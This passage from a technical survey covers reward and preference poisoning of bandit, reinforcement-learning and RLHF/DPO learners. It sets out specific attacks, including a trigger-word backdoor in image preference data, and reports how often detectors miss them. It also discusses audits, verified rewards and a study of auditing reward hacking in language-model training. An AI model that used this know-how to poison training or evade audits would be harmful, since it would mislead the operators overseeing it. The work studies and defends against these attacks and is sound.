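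Zuo's attack requires a gap between an arm's average and the target's that grows exponentially with the number of times the learner has picked the arm. As a result, the learner picks each non-target arm at most about ½ ln ln T times in T rounds, rounded up, which is twice in a million rounds. Zuo simulated a million-round problem with two arms, a noise level of σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1 between the arms. The attack changed the rewards by 1.3 in total, compared with 23.6 for the attack by Jun and colleagues. With a gap of 1, the totals were 2.4 and 129.4. Since the learner never picked the non-target arm more than twice, Zuo's attack changed that arm's rewards by an average of at least 0.65 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, or 6.5 and 12 times the noise level.

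Such large changes are easy to detect if a genuine reward precedes them. Suppose the best article has an honest first score of 0.7 and the attacker wants UCB1 to abandon it after the second score. The average of the two scores must fall to about −0.14, so the second must be about −0.99. That drop of 1.69 exceeds the 1.28 at which the homogeneity test raises an alarm.

Zuo instead assumes that the learner tries the target first, and alters every reward from the other arms, starting with the first. In the running example with that order, every other article's first score would be at least 1.02 below the target's, and the site would show each of those articles only once in 10,000 visits. Zuo's earlier paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), notes that an attacker who knows T in advance needs only one large change per arm. With only one score per article, there is nothing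 for the homogeneity test to compare. The operator could recognize the scores as too low only by knowing what scores are plausible, but could also show the articles again. Under Zuo's rule, the required gap grows so fast that by an article's third score, its average would have fallen too steeply to pass the test.

Epsilon-greedy collects such additional rewards automatically. It picks every arm at random in order log T rounds, and the attacker has to hold down the averages of the non-target arms throughout. Zuo proves that an attack on this learner must change the rewards by a total of at least order Δ log T. The attacker can't reduce that total by making the learner abandon an arm, and the operator gets a longer record from each arm to test.

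## Rewards with structure: linear models, Markov decision processes and human preferences

The tests so far check each arm separately. In many systems, the operator also assumes that the rewards of different arms are related, and checking that relation can reveal a constant shift that every single-arm test misses.

### Linear rewards

The simplest such relation is linear. Each arm a has a known list of numerical features xₐ, such as an article's length and age, and its reward is

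r = xₐ · θ + noise.

Here θ is an unknown list of weights that all arms share, so rewards from one arm also give information about the others. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

Suppose a single feature equals 0.3 for the target article and 0.6 for a better one, and its true weight is 1, so the mean scores are 0.3 and 0.6. An attacker who subtracts 0.48 from each of the better article's scores lowers its mean to 0.12. If the two articles were unrelated, no test could detect this. But the model uses the same weight for both, and the target's scores now imply a weight of 1 while the other article's imply 0.2.

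The operator can check this with the homogeneity test's intervals. With σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and two arms, if 1,000 scores from the target average 0.3, the interval for its mean is 0.281 to 0.319. The better article's mean must then be between 0.561 and 0.639. One poisoned score of 0.12 gives an interval from −0.19 to 0.43, which doesn't overlap that range. With normal noise, the first poisoned score is low enough to raise the alarm about 90% of the time. The homogeneity test's false-alarm guarantee also applies to this check.

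With one feature, only a weight of 1 leaves the target's mean reward unchanged, so every attack that leaves the target's rewards alone contradicts the model. An attacker can still fit the model by changing the target's rewards too. A false weight of −1 gives a mean of −0.3 for the target and −0.6 for the alternative, which makes the target the better choice. But the attacker then has to subtract 0.6 on almost every visit, or about 6,000 in total over 10,000 visits.

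A second feature can make a small attack fit the model. If the target has features (0.3, 0) and the better article has (0.6, 0.6), with true weights (1, 0), the means are again 0.3 and 0.6. The false weights (1, −0.8) leave the target at 0.3 and lower the other article to 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12. The attacker subtracts the same 0.48 as before, but now the rewards are exactly those of an unattacked site with true weights (1, −0.8). No test can detect the attack unless the operator has a reason to rule out those weights, such as knowing that the second feature doesn't put readers off.

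### When suitable false weights exist

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, showed that whether an attack on a linear bandit can succeed with sublinear total corruption depends on whether certain false weights exist. These weights must leave the target arm's mean unchanged, make every other arm look worse than the target, and have a Euclidean length of at most 1. If they exist, an attacker who knows the true weights can mislead any learner with sublinear regret. If they don't, no attack with sublinear total corruption succeeds against LinUCB, a standard learner that estimates the weights by regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB1 does.

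The limit on the length affects how far the attacker can lower the better article's mean. In the two-feature example, the true weights (1, 0) already have length 1, so the attacker can't change the second weight without exceeding the limit. If the limit were √2, the second weight could go as low as −1, and the better article's mean would fall to 0.

An additional arm can also protect the learner. In an example from the paper, the target has features (0, 1), a second arm has (1, 2) and a third has (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the mean rewards are 1, 3 and 1. To keep the target's mean at 1, the attacker must choose false weights of the form (α, 1). The second arm then has mean 2 + α and the third 2 − α. These add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more, which is higher than the target's mean. Without the third arm, the attacker could use the false weights (−2, 1) to lower the second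 arm's mean from 3 to 0. Ordinary bandits never have this protection, because the attacker can lower each arm's mean without affecting any other.

Even when suitable weights exist, the relation between arms can leave the attacker little room to overshoot. In an ordinary bandit, an attacker who doesn't know the gaps can subtract a large number such as 100. But suppose the third arm has the features (−0.9, 0), a case of a variation that Wang, Xu and Wang describe. The second arm then falls below the target only if α is less than −1, and the third stays below it only if α is greater than about −1.11. The attacker must therefore take between 2 and 2.11 off the second arm's mean and add between 1.8 and 1.9 to the third's. An attacker who doesn't know the true weights would be unlikely to get this right from the first reward.

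### Markov decision processes

In a bandit, a choice affects only the current reward. In a Markov decision process (MDP), it also affects the situation, or state, that the learner faces next. For example, whether a robot leans forward or back changes its options a moment later. The learner goes through T episodes of H steps each. A policy π specifies which action to take in each state at each step. The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected rewards from the remaining steps.

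In a linear MDP, each state-action pair (s, a) has a known list of d features, φ(s, a). The mean reward at step h is φ(s, a) · θₕ, which lies between 0 and 1. The probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features. The features can be nonlinear functions of the state, so the model covers more than straight-line relationships. Any MDP with finitely many states and actions fits the model if each pair gets its own feature.

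*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends the attackability test to linear MDPs. Let π† be the policy that the attacker wants the learner to follow. The test looks for false weights θ′ₕ that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

Q′(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε

φ(s, π†(s)) · θ′ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ

‖θ′ₕ‖ ≤ √d

The first two constraints apply at every step and in every state that the target policy can reach, and Q′ is the Q-value under the false weights. The first constraint makes the target action better than every other action by at least ε. A rival action can look worse because of its own reward or because of the rewards in the states it leads to. The second leaves the rewards of the target policy unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to change any rewards while the learner follows it. The third limits the size of the false weights. The paper shows that its result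 also holds if the limit is instead on each change to a reward.

The problem is a convex program, which standard software can solve when there are finitely many states and actions. The MDP is attackable if and only if the largest margin ε* is positive. Attackable means that, for any learner with sublinear regret, some attack of sublinear cost makes the learner follow the target policy in all but o(T) episodes, with high probability in long runs. With H = 1, the result reduces to the one for linear bandits.

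The "only if" half requires just one learner on which attacks fail. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, which applies the LinUCB idea to Q-values, so other learners with sublinear regret may still be vulnerable in the same MDP. The full proof covers negative ε*. For ε* = 0, the paper gives a short argument that considers only attacks of the form the program describes.

The experiments used three simulated control tasks: making a two-legged robot run, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pendulum upright. The attacker wanted the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill and the pendulum to stay at a right angle. None of these tasks is exactly linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that make them approximately linear. Different training runs produced different features, and the test classified some versions of the same task as vulnerable and others as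 robust. The researchers collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Vulnerable versions: attacker reached the goal | Robust versions: attacker failed |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted the outcome well, but the attacker still succeeded in 7% to 12% of the versions the test classified as robust. The theorem applies to exactly linear problems and very long runs, and the paper points out that it may not hold for the original task.

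### Attackable does not mean undetectable

Attackability is about whether an attack succeeds and how much it must change the rewards, and its definition doesn't include a detection test. Neither *When Can You Poison Rewards?* nor Wang, Xu and Wang test their attacks against a detector. Two parts of the theory are still relevant to detection.

One attack proves the "if" half. Before the first round, the attacker chooses false weights that fit the target's genuine rewards, then makes every non-target reward agree with them. If the altered rewards also have plausible noise and stay in the valid range, the record has the same distribution as one from an honest problem with those weights, so the attack is indistinguishable. Wang, Xu and Wang add subgaussian noise to the false rewards so that they look less suspicious. The version for MDPs sets each altered reward exactly equal to φ(s, a) · θ′ₕ,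 so an operator who knows that genuine rewards vary would notice the missing noise.

The program limits the size of the weights but not the rewards they produce, so it may return a positive margin for an attack that checking the range of the rewards would detect.

The other part covers negative ε*. Suppose an attack of sublinear cost succeeds against some learner with sublinear regret, and the record fits the linear model. The learner has almost always followed the target policy, and the average change to the target's rewards has gone to zero. Any weights that fit the record must therefore leave the target's means unchanged. They must also make the target at least as good as everything else, or the learner wouldn't have followed it. Such weights would give the program a margin of zero or more, which contradicts the assumption that ε* is negative. So when ε* is negative, a successful attack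 of sublinear cost must produce rewards that contradict the linear model somewhere. The operator may still need many rewards to find the contradiction, and a learner under attack collects few from the options it avoids.

An attacker who doesn't know the true weights leaves more evidence. In the first stage of Wang, Xu and Wang's practical attack, the attacker feeds the learner rewards from an invented problem in which the target is best, while observing the target's genuine rewards. In the second, the attacker computes suitable false weights and switches to them. Wang, Xu and Wang acknowledge that the two stages have different reward distributions and that a homogeneity test could detect the switch, but they leave learners that use such a test to future work.

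Their attack on LinUCB also includes a reward that almost any check would catch. The first time the learner picks the target in the second stage, the attacker uses a single reward to offset all the false target rewards from the first stage. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the recommended first stage lasts about 100 rounds. If the learner picked the target 80 times in that stage and the attacker overstated its mean by 0.5 each time, the correcting reward is 40 below the target's normal level, or 400 times a noise level of 0.1.

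This attack requires a much larger total change to the rewards than attacks on ordinary bandits, growing roughly like T to the power 3/4 instead of the logarithm of T. In simulations with 30 arms, ten features and σ = 0.1, the attack still got both LinUCB and a learner designed to resist corruption to pick the target in most of 10,000 rounds. The researchers drew the problems at random and kept only the attackable ones, so the simulations don't show how common attackable problems are.

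### Human preferences as noisy labels

Developers of language models often start without a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and label the better one. A reward model learns from these labels to score each answer, and the score serves as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels.

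The usual noise model for such labels is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), an annotator prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The odds in favour of A are therefore exp(r(A) − r(B)). If A scores 3 higher than B, the annotator prefers A about 95% of the time. Both choices have nonzero probability however large the difference, so a single flipped label never contradicts the model.

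A pattern of labels can contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because the model requires the odds to be consistent across comparisons. If annotators prefer A to B with odds of 3 to 1, and B to C with odds of 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Suppose an attacker flips enough of the A–C labels to reduce this to 40%. With 100 labels for each pair, the result would be almost seven standard errors from what the other two pairs imply.

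An attacker can keep the labels consistent by flipping more of them. To make A appear to have a lower score, the attacker must also flip labels in the comparison of A with B, until annotators seem to prefer A only about 18% of the time instead of 75%. Per 100 labels for each pair, this takes about 57 flips on top of the 50 between A and C. If the attacker picks the labels to flip at random from those that favour A, the resulting labels have exactly the distribution that honest labels would have if A were a worse answer. As with linear rewards, an attack that fits the model requires more corruption than one that contradicts it.

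This check is seldom possible with real preference data, because they usually contain few repeated comparisons of the same answers. The reward model must generalise from one pair to another, and a large neural network can represent many scoring rules. Annotators also disagree, so honest labels may violate the Bradley–Terry model too. A limited search found no study that measured how well testing for such violations detects poisoned labels.

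A reward model can ordinarily disagree with many more labels than an attacker may need to flip. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and found that it disagreed with 25% of the labels in a collection of conversations and 20% in a collection of summaries. Reversing those labels led DPO to produce better models, which suggests that many of them were honest mistakes. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. If an operator flagged every disputed label in a collection of 100,000, at the 25% rate, about 25,000 labels would be flagged, and such an attacker would have flipped at most 300 of them.

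Such a small number of flips can matter because the attacker chooses which labels to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses DPO for models whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, up to a normalising term. Flipping a label changes the training loss by an amount linear in the model's parameters, so each flip pushes the parameters in a fixed direction with fixed strength. Random errors mostly weaken the preferences that the model learns, whereas an attacker can choose flips that all push in the same direction. Adding new pairs is less efficient, because the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, according to a 2025 result by Nika and colleagues that the paper cites.

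A more realistic noise model can make detection harder. The simplest models assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets this probability depend on the prompt and the answers, including their length. Its estimates were close to the true probabilities in tests where those were known. But if an operator accepts that annotators make more mistakes with long answers, an attacker's label flips on long answers may look like ordinary errors. The wider noise model enlarges the clean class, as a looser σ does for numerical rewards. Such methods, like those in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), aim to train a good model despite wrong labels, which doesn't require detecting tampering.

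### Detection rates for poisoned preferences

According to *SAFER*, most studies of preference poisoning show that it works but don't systematically examine how to detect or correct it. *The Alignment Illusion*, by Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), is an exception. They studied text-to-image models that learn from pairs of images, one of which annotators preferred. The attacker wanted the model to add a certain feature whenever the prompt contained a certain word, for example to put glasses on anyone described as old.

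In the main version of the attack, the attacker contributes pairs of images but doesn't change the labels. The better image in each pair has small, barely noticeable alterations that make it resemble the attacker's chosen feature in the reward model's internal representation. Annotators prefer this image because it is the better picture. Since the labels reflect their real preferences, comparing the labels with a noise model could not expose the attack. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the chosen feature appeared in up to 97% of the images generated for prompts with the trigger word, although one of the six goals failed on one of the two models.

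Duan and colleagues tested six detectors. Four flagged unusual internal representations, either of the preferred image or of the difference between the two images, using Mahalanobis distance (how far a point lies from the bulk of the data) or an isolation forest (how easily random splits separate a point from the rest). The other two used a reward model trained on clean data and flagged pairs in which the preferred image had a low score or scored only slightly higher than the other. The researchers set each detector's threshold on held-out clean pairs. The second column gives the probability that a poisoned pair looks more unusual than a clean one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

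| Detector | Poisoned pair ranks higher | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, preferred image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation forest, preferred image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis, difference | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, difference | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Score of preferred image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Advantage in score | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

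Both isolation forests flagged poisoned pairs less often than clean ones. The best detector missed more than three quarters of the poisoned pairs even at a 5% false alarm rate. Even that result may be too favourable, because the poisoned images came from one image generator and the clean ones from 18, so the detector may partly have recognised the generator.

Human reviewers did no better. Three annotators examined 120 poisoned pairs and together preferred the attacker's intended image in 91.67% of them. They flagged only one pair as anomalous. The researchers describe this study as small.

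These rates measure how well a detector identifies individual pairs. Detecting whether a dataset contains any poison can be easier. In 10,000 pairs with 2% poisoned, the best detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 538 pairs, compared with 500 in a clean dataset. That count has a standard deviation of about 22, so an operator who accepted a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a clean dataset would notice the excess only about half the time. With 100,000 pairs, the excess would be more than five standard deviations. But the operator would have to know the detector's false-alarm rate on this data precisely, since a true rate of 5.4% instead of 5% would produce about the same excess without an attack.

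### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose actions in MDPs with very many states. The average reward changes even without an attack, because the learner improves and reaches different states, so a homogeneity test on the whole reward stream would raise false alarms. The reward distribution for a given state and action might stay fixed, but with continuous measurements the learner hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. To test the rewards, an operator therefore needs a model that predicts them from the state and action, and an attacker can hide changes to the rewards within any error in that model.

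*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a related attack that alters recorded next states instead of rewards. A learner uses these records to update its world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. To avoid detection, the attacker changes only some of the records and keeps the alterations close in size to the model's ordinary prediction errors. The attack evaded a filter for large deviations, a CUSUM test, which adds up deviations over time to reveal a persistent bias, and a training method that discards badly fitting data. It also substantially reduced performance in simulated control tasks. None of these defences had been adapted to the attack, so a better-informed test might still catch it.

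There is less evidence that altered rewards escape detection. The attack in *When Critics Disagree* (2026) targets a learner that controls a wireless network. It subtracts a limited amount from a few rewards, at irregular times when the learner's two estimates of future reward disagree. The paper calls the attack stealthy because the changes are small, sparse and irregular. This suggests that the attack is hard to detect, but doesn't show how often a detector would catch it.

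Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, defend a similar system by capping extreme rewards and filtering out statistically unusual ones. They judge the defence by how well the network performs under attack, which can show that the defence limits the damage, but not how many altered rewards the filter catches or how many genuine ones it removes. They also mention an earlier detection method by Bouhaddi and Adi, which uses the variance of rewards and trains the learner in several environments. A limited search found no study of deep reinforcement learning that reports both a false-alarm rate and a detection rate for poisoned rewards.

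## Detecting a hidden shift with trusted data

Trusted baseline data can reveal a constant shift that the observed rewards alone can't. This data consists of rewards, or facts about their distribution, that the attacker couldn't influence. If an attacker lowers the best article's mean score from 0.7 to 0.45, the observed scores look like those of an unattacked article with a mean of 0.45, but a trusted sample still averages about 0.7. The operator can detect the shift by testing whether the trusted and observed scores could have the same mean.

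### Where trusted data comes from

Rewards recorded before the attacker gained access are often the easiest trusted data to get. The operator has to know when the attacker gained access and store the earlier rewards where the attacker can't change them. If the attacker subtracts the same 0.25 from those rewards, the comparison won't reveal the shift. Old rewards may also be out of date, and new articles don't have any, which is a serious limitation for a news site.

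A known mean, for example from a controlled trial, works like a trusted sample of unlimited size. It has to describe the same visitors, scored the same way, so an average published by another site is a poor substitute.

An arm with a known payoff gives a different kind of protection. Suppose the site can fill the space with a paid slot that earns exactly 0.6 per visit. If an attacker wants the learner to prefer a target with a mean of 0.5 and leaves the target's scores alone, they have to lower the slot's apparent payoff, and the first altered reward exposes the attack. But the slot reveals only changes to its own rewards, so the attacker can still hide the best article's advantage and leave the site earning 0.6 per visit instead of 0.7. A slot that paid less than the target would give no protection.

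The operator can also verify individual rewards, either by fetching them through a secure channel or by checking them afterwards against the original log. Verified rewards are up to date and available for new articles, but each one takes resources to obtain, and the check must use a route that the attacker doesn't control. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* similarly argues that when the reward observed in a state is too high, a learner can correct it only if it can learn about that state from another source, such as a supervisor's occasional careful evaluation.

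### How many trusted rewards a test needs

Suppose the operator has n trusted scores and m observed scores from one article, all with normal noise of standard deviation σ. The trusted average minus the observed average then has standard deviation

σ√(1/n + 1/m),

which is close to σ/√n when observed scores are plentiful. Without an attack, the difference exceeds 1.645σ/√n in 5% of cases, so an alarm at that level has a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%. A shift of A moves the centre of the difference to A. For the alarm to sound 95% of the time, A must lie another 1.645σ/√n above the threshold. This gives A ≥ 3.29σ/√n, or

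n ≥ 10.8σ²/A².

With normal noise and σ = 0.1, two trusted scores are enough to detect a shift of 0.25, and 44 are enough to detect a shift of 0.05. An operator who assumes only subgaussian noise must use the tail bound, which raises the constant from 10.8 to 24 and the sample sizes to 4 and 96. Testing ten articles at a joint false-alarm rate of 5% raises the sample sizes for normal noise to 3 and 72 per article.

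The operator can choose A based on how much loss the site can tolerate. To mislead the learner, a shift must exceed an article's lead over the target, so an undetected shift smaller than 0.05 causes a loss of less than 0.05 per visit.

When there are few observed scores, the condition becomes 1/n + 1/m ≤ A²/(10.8σ²), and a large trusted sample can't fully make up for a small observed one.

| Shift | Trusted scores needed, observed scores plentiful | With 100 observed scores | With 20 observed scores |
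|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 77 | no number is enough |

An attack typically leaves few observed scores for the best article. A larger shift leaves even fewer, but is also easier to detect. With a shift of 1, UCB1 shows the best article about twice, and a single trusted score exposes the attack.

### Baselines that are out of date

If an article's honest mean has moved since the operator recorded the baseline, a difference between old and new scores doesn't prove tampering. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) studies how a learner can use old rewards whose means may differ from the current ones. It doesn't consider an attacker, but its impossibility result applies here too. The result compares two problems with identical old records, in which the first arm looks slightly better than the second. In the first problem, the first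 arm is still better, but in the second problem, the second arm has since become better. Even with unlimited old records, a learner that relies on them enough to do much better than UCB on the first problem tries the second arm too rarely to discover the change in the second problem.

Old records help if the operator knows a limit V on how far the mean can have moved. Cheung and Lyu's learner computes an upper bound from the pooled old and new rewards, widening the margin of error by V times the share of old rewards in the pool. It also computes the ordinary upper bound from new rewards alone and uses the smaller of the two, so it ignores the old rewards when V is large.

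A detection test can make the same allowance by adding V to its threshold. In the worst case, though, the honest mean has risen by V, which hides part of the attacker's shift. The operator then needs

n ≥ 10.8σ²/(A − 2V)²

trusted scores. With V = 0.05, detecting a shift of 0.25 takes five trusted scores instead of two, and no sample size guarantees detection of a shift of 0.1 or less. For an article whose expected score can fall by 0.3 in a week, a week-old baseline could miss a shift of 0.6.

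### Random audits

Verified rewards allow a more direct check. The operator picks rewards at random and compares each one that the learner received with its true value. If the verifier makes no mistakes, a single mismatch proves tampering, however small the change and whatever the noise. If the operator audits each reward with probability p and the attacker alters k rewards, the probability of catching at least one is

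1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the operator audits 1% of rewards, or about 100 in 10,000 visits, the probability of auditing at least one altered reward is about 99.3% when 500 are altered but only 39.5% when 50 are. To catch an attack on 50 rewards with 95% probability, the operator would have to audit 5.8% of all rewards, or about 580.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can't tell in time which rewards the operator will audit. An attacker who can tell will leave those rewards unaltered, so every comparison will match. The audited rewards still form a trusted sample from the same period as the altered ones. Their average differs from the unaudited average by the size of the shift, and by the earlier calculation two audited rewards are enough to detect a shift of 0.25. Natural drift matters little because the operator collects both groups at the same time.

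### Which rewards to audit

Auditing all rewards at the same rate wastes most of the audits, because attackers mainly alter rewards from arms that the learner then abandons. In the running example, Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB1 with a margin of 0.2 alters at most about 205 of the 10,000 rewards, so about 98 of 100 uniform audits would check a genuine reward from the target article. Those 100 audits would still have an 87% chance of catching an attack that altered all 205 rewards. The chance falls below 9% if the attacker makes one large change to a single reward from each of the nine other articles, as in Zuo's attack.

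The operator could instead audit the first ten scores from each article. This takes at most 100 audits and catches both attacks with certainty, but an attacker who knows the rule will wait until the eleventh score. A less predictable rule is to audit an article's n-th score with probability 3/n, which always covers the first three scores and covers later ones less and less often. With 9,800 visits to the target and 23 to each other article, this takes about 105 audits.

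The rule suits learners that use running averages. If an article has k honest scores before the attack and n scores in total after it, and the attacker alters every score after the first k, the probability that the audits miss every altered score is about (k/n)³. An attacker who subtracts 0.25 needs four altered scores for every honest one to mislead the learner. By then k/n is 1/5, so the probability of escaping every audit is below 1%, whether the article started with ten honest scores or 1,000. The attacker needs fewer altered scores if the changes are larger, but the homogeneity test and the range check are good at catching larger changes.

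Limiting the size of rewards also gives the operator more to audit. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard version of UCB picks every arm at least ln(t/2) times by round t, no matter what rewards it receives. For ten arms, the result applies from about round 650,000 and guarantees at least 14 rewards from each arm in a million rounds. Without a limit on rewards, Zuo's attack reduces this number to two.

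Auditors of language model training face a similar choice. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A wrongly accepted answer therefore has the most influence when few others in its group pass. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies training in which a weak verifier checks every answer and a strong one audits a few. It recommends first auditing the groups in which the fewest answers pass the weak verifier, and giving cheating answers a lower reward than ordinary failures. In 33 of 39 runs, a quantity based on the influence of uncaught cheating correctly predicted whether training would suppress the cheating. The experiments covered only two environments, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't compare these predictions with a simple baseline.

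### Learning only from verified rewards

An operator with a verifier doesn't have to detect the attack, because the learner can ignore unverified rewards. Rangi and colleagues designed learners on this principle for the standard threat model, but with all rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, the learner decides whether to use the verifier to get the true reward or accept one the attacker may have altered.

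Their simplest learner, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), verifies every reward until it has identified the best arm with probability at least 1 − 1/T. It then picks that arm in every remaining round and disregards the rewards. The expected number of verifications is at most of order

Σᵢ ln T / Δᵢ²,

where the sum covers the inferior arms, and the regret is at most of order Σᵢ ln T / Δᵢ. This is the same order as for UCB without an attack. The bounds don't depend on how many rewards the attacker alters, because altered rewards never enter the estimates.

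In the running example, suppose the operator knows that the best article is at least 0.2 better than every other. The operator can then identify it from 12 verified scores per article, 120 in all, with an error probability below 1 in 10,000. If the operator doesn't know the gap, Secure-ETC has to keep verifying scores until the data are clear enough to identify the best article, and in rare cases it may never finish exploring.

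Secure-UCB avoids a separate exploration phase. It works like UCB, but computes each arm's average and bonus from verified rewards only. It verifies the next reward from an arm as long as the arm has at most

1,200 ln T / Δ̂²

verified rewards, where Δ̂ is a cautious estimate of the gap between the best two arms. The regret and the number of verifications are again logarithmic in T. But the constants, which Rangi and colleagues chose for the proof, are enormous. For T = 10,000, the limit is above 11,000 even with the largest possible gap of 1, so Secure-UCB would verify every single reward. With a gap of 0.2, it would almost certainly do so in any run shorter than about 386,000 rounds.

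Rangi and colleagues prove that an otherwise consistent learner cannot keep its regret logarithmic if the number of rewards it verifies grows more slowly than log T. In their proof, the attacker replaces every unverified reward with 0, so only verified rewards contain any information about the arms.

### When the number of verifications is limited

A fixed budget makes the guarantee much weaker. If the learner can verify at most B rewards and the attacker can change as many as desired, then for K arms there is always a problem on which the regret is at least of order

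T√(K/B).

In the proof, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability slightly above 1/2, and the others do so with probability exactly 1/2. The attacker replaces every unverified reward with a fair coin toss. The unverified rewards then look like uncorrupted rewards from equally good arms, and the best arm's advantage is too small to detect with B verified rewards.

This is consistent with the logarithmic result, which assumes a fixed gap. The number of verifications needed grows with 1/Δ², so any given budget is too small for some gaps. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the worst-case total is at least of order T^(2/3), however the learner divides it between verification and regret.

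The guarantee improves if the attacker's total change to the rewards, C, is limited too. Secure-BARBAR divides the budget equally among the arms and verifies each arm's first rewards until its share runs out. From then on, it uses unverified rewards as well, but doesn't let an arm's estimate move further than a set margin from the arm's verified average. Apart from logarithmic factors and the number of arms, the part of the regret due to the attack is at most of order

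min{C, T/√B}.

Without verification, regret of order C is unavoidable. The guarantee applies only to a weaker attacker, who must choose the changes before seeing which arm the learner picks. For the stronger attacker, Rangi and colleagues sketch a version that requires the learner to know C, and they leave the case of unknown C open. The bound is also uninformative for short runs. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and error probabilities of 5%, the term that depends on B exceeds 10,000 even if the learner verifies every reward, so only the limit on C gives any assurance.

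### Verifiers that attackers can see, and verifiers that err

Rangi and colleagues limit the number of verifications for Secure-ETC and Secure-UCB only on average, and leave a strict limit to further work. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, sets a strict limit and lets the attacker know which rewards the learner is about to verify. For a single learner with one kind of reward, once the verification budget reaches order K ln(KT)/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap, the regret no longer depends on how much the attacker changes. The attacker gains nothing from this knowledge because the learner uses the verified rewards directly instead of looking for mismatches. Like Rangi and colleagues, Shi assumes that a verified reward is always the true reward.

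Even rare mistakes by the verifier change how an operator should read an audit. Suppose the verifier has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a mismatch when it checks a genuine reward. An audit of 100 genuine rewards will then produce one false mismatch on average, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. If the operator raises an alarm only at four or more mismatches, the false-alarm rate is 1.8%. This rule detects an attacker who has altered 5% of the rewards with a probability of about 85%. With an error-free verifier, the operator could raise an alarm at the first mismatch and detect the same attack with a probability of more than 99%.

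*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) requires much less of the verifier. In its setting, several evaluators score each choice, and an evaluator who is honest on some topics may be biased on others. An audit occurs with probability p and shows only whether the choice was good or bad. The learner compares this result with each evaluator's score to learn whom to trust on which topics. The comparison can often be wrong, as long as it identifies a trustworthy evaluator more reliably than chance.

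They also prove that regret is linear without audits if dishonest evaluators form a majority on some topics, because two problems with different best choices can produce the same scores. The two problems in the published construction don't quite produce the same scores. In one, the dishonest evaluators happen to report the truth, so everyone agrees, while in the other a minority dissents. Letting some of the dishonest evaluators dissent in the first problem too would repair the proof.

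With audits, the main regret bound contains a term that grows with √(T/p), where T is the number of rounds and p is the audit rate. Auditing 1% of rounds makes this term ten times as large as auditing every round would. Another term grows in proportion to T because the learner treats evaluators as trustworthy if their bias is below a set tolerance. In simulations, the method found the right choices when 80% of the evaluators were dishonest, while taking the mean or median of the evaluators' scores failed.

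If the verifier's mistakes are random and their rates are known, the operator can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier of language model answers by two rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting correct ones. Corrections based on these rates improved training, and an appeals procedure for rejected answers helped to estimate the second rate. The same kind of correction works for trusted clicks. If the verifier reports 10% of clicks as non-clicks and 10% of non-clicks as clicks, a true click rate of q appears as 0.1 + 0.8q. The operator can solve this for q, but needs at least 56% more trusted clicks and non-clicks to match the precision of an error-free verifier. The correction fails if the attacker can influence which mistakes the verifier makes, because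 the error rates may then differ between articles and reproduce the shift that the trusted data should reveal.

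## Choosing a learner when poisoning cannot be ruled out

An operator who can't verify rewards can prepare for an attack that may go unnoticed by either running tests alongside an ordinary learner such as UCB1 or using a learner that still makes acceptable choices when some of its rewards are false. The second approach works whether or not anyone detects the false rewards.

To compare a detection test with a tolerant learner, suppose that all nine inferior articles in the running example have a mean reward of 0.5. On clean data, UCB1 shows each of them about 19 times in 10,000 visits and loses about 34 in total expected reward. Adding a test doesn't increase this loss unless it raises an alarm, which happens in at most 5% of runs on clean data. But if an attack escapes the test, the site loses nearly 2,000. A tolerant learner loses more on clean data, but it limits the loss from undetected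 attacks as long as the attack cost, C, isn't too large.

### Wider confidence intervals

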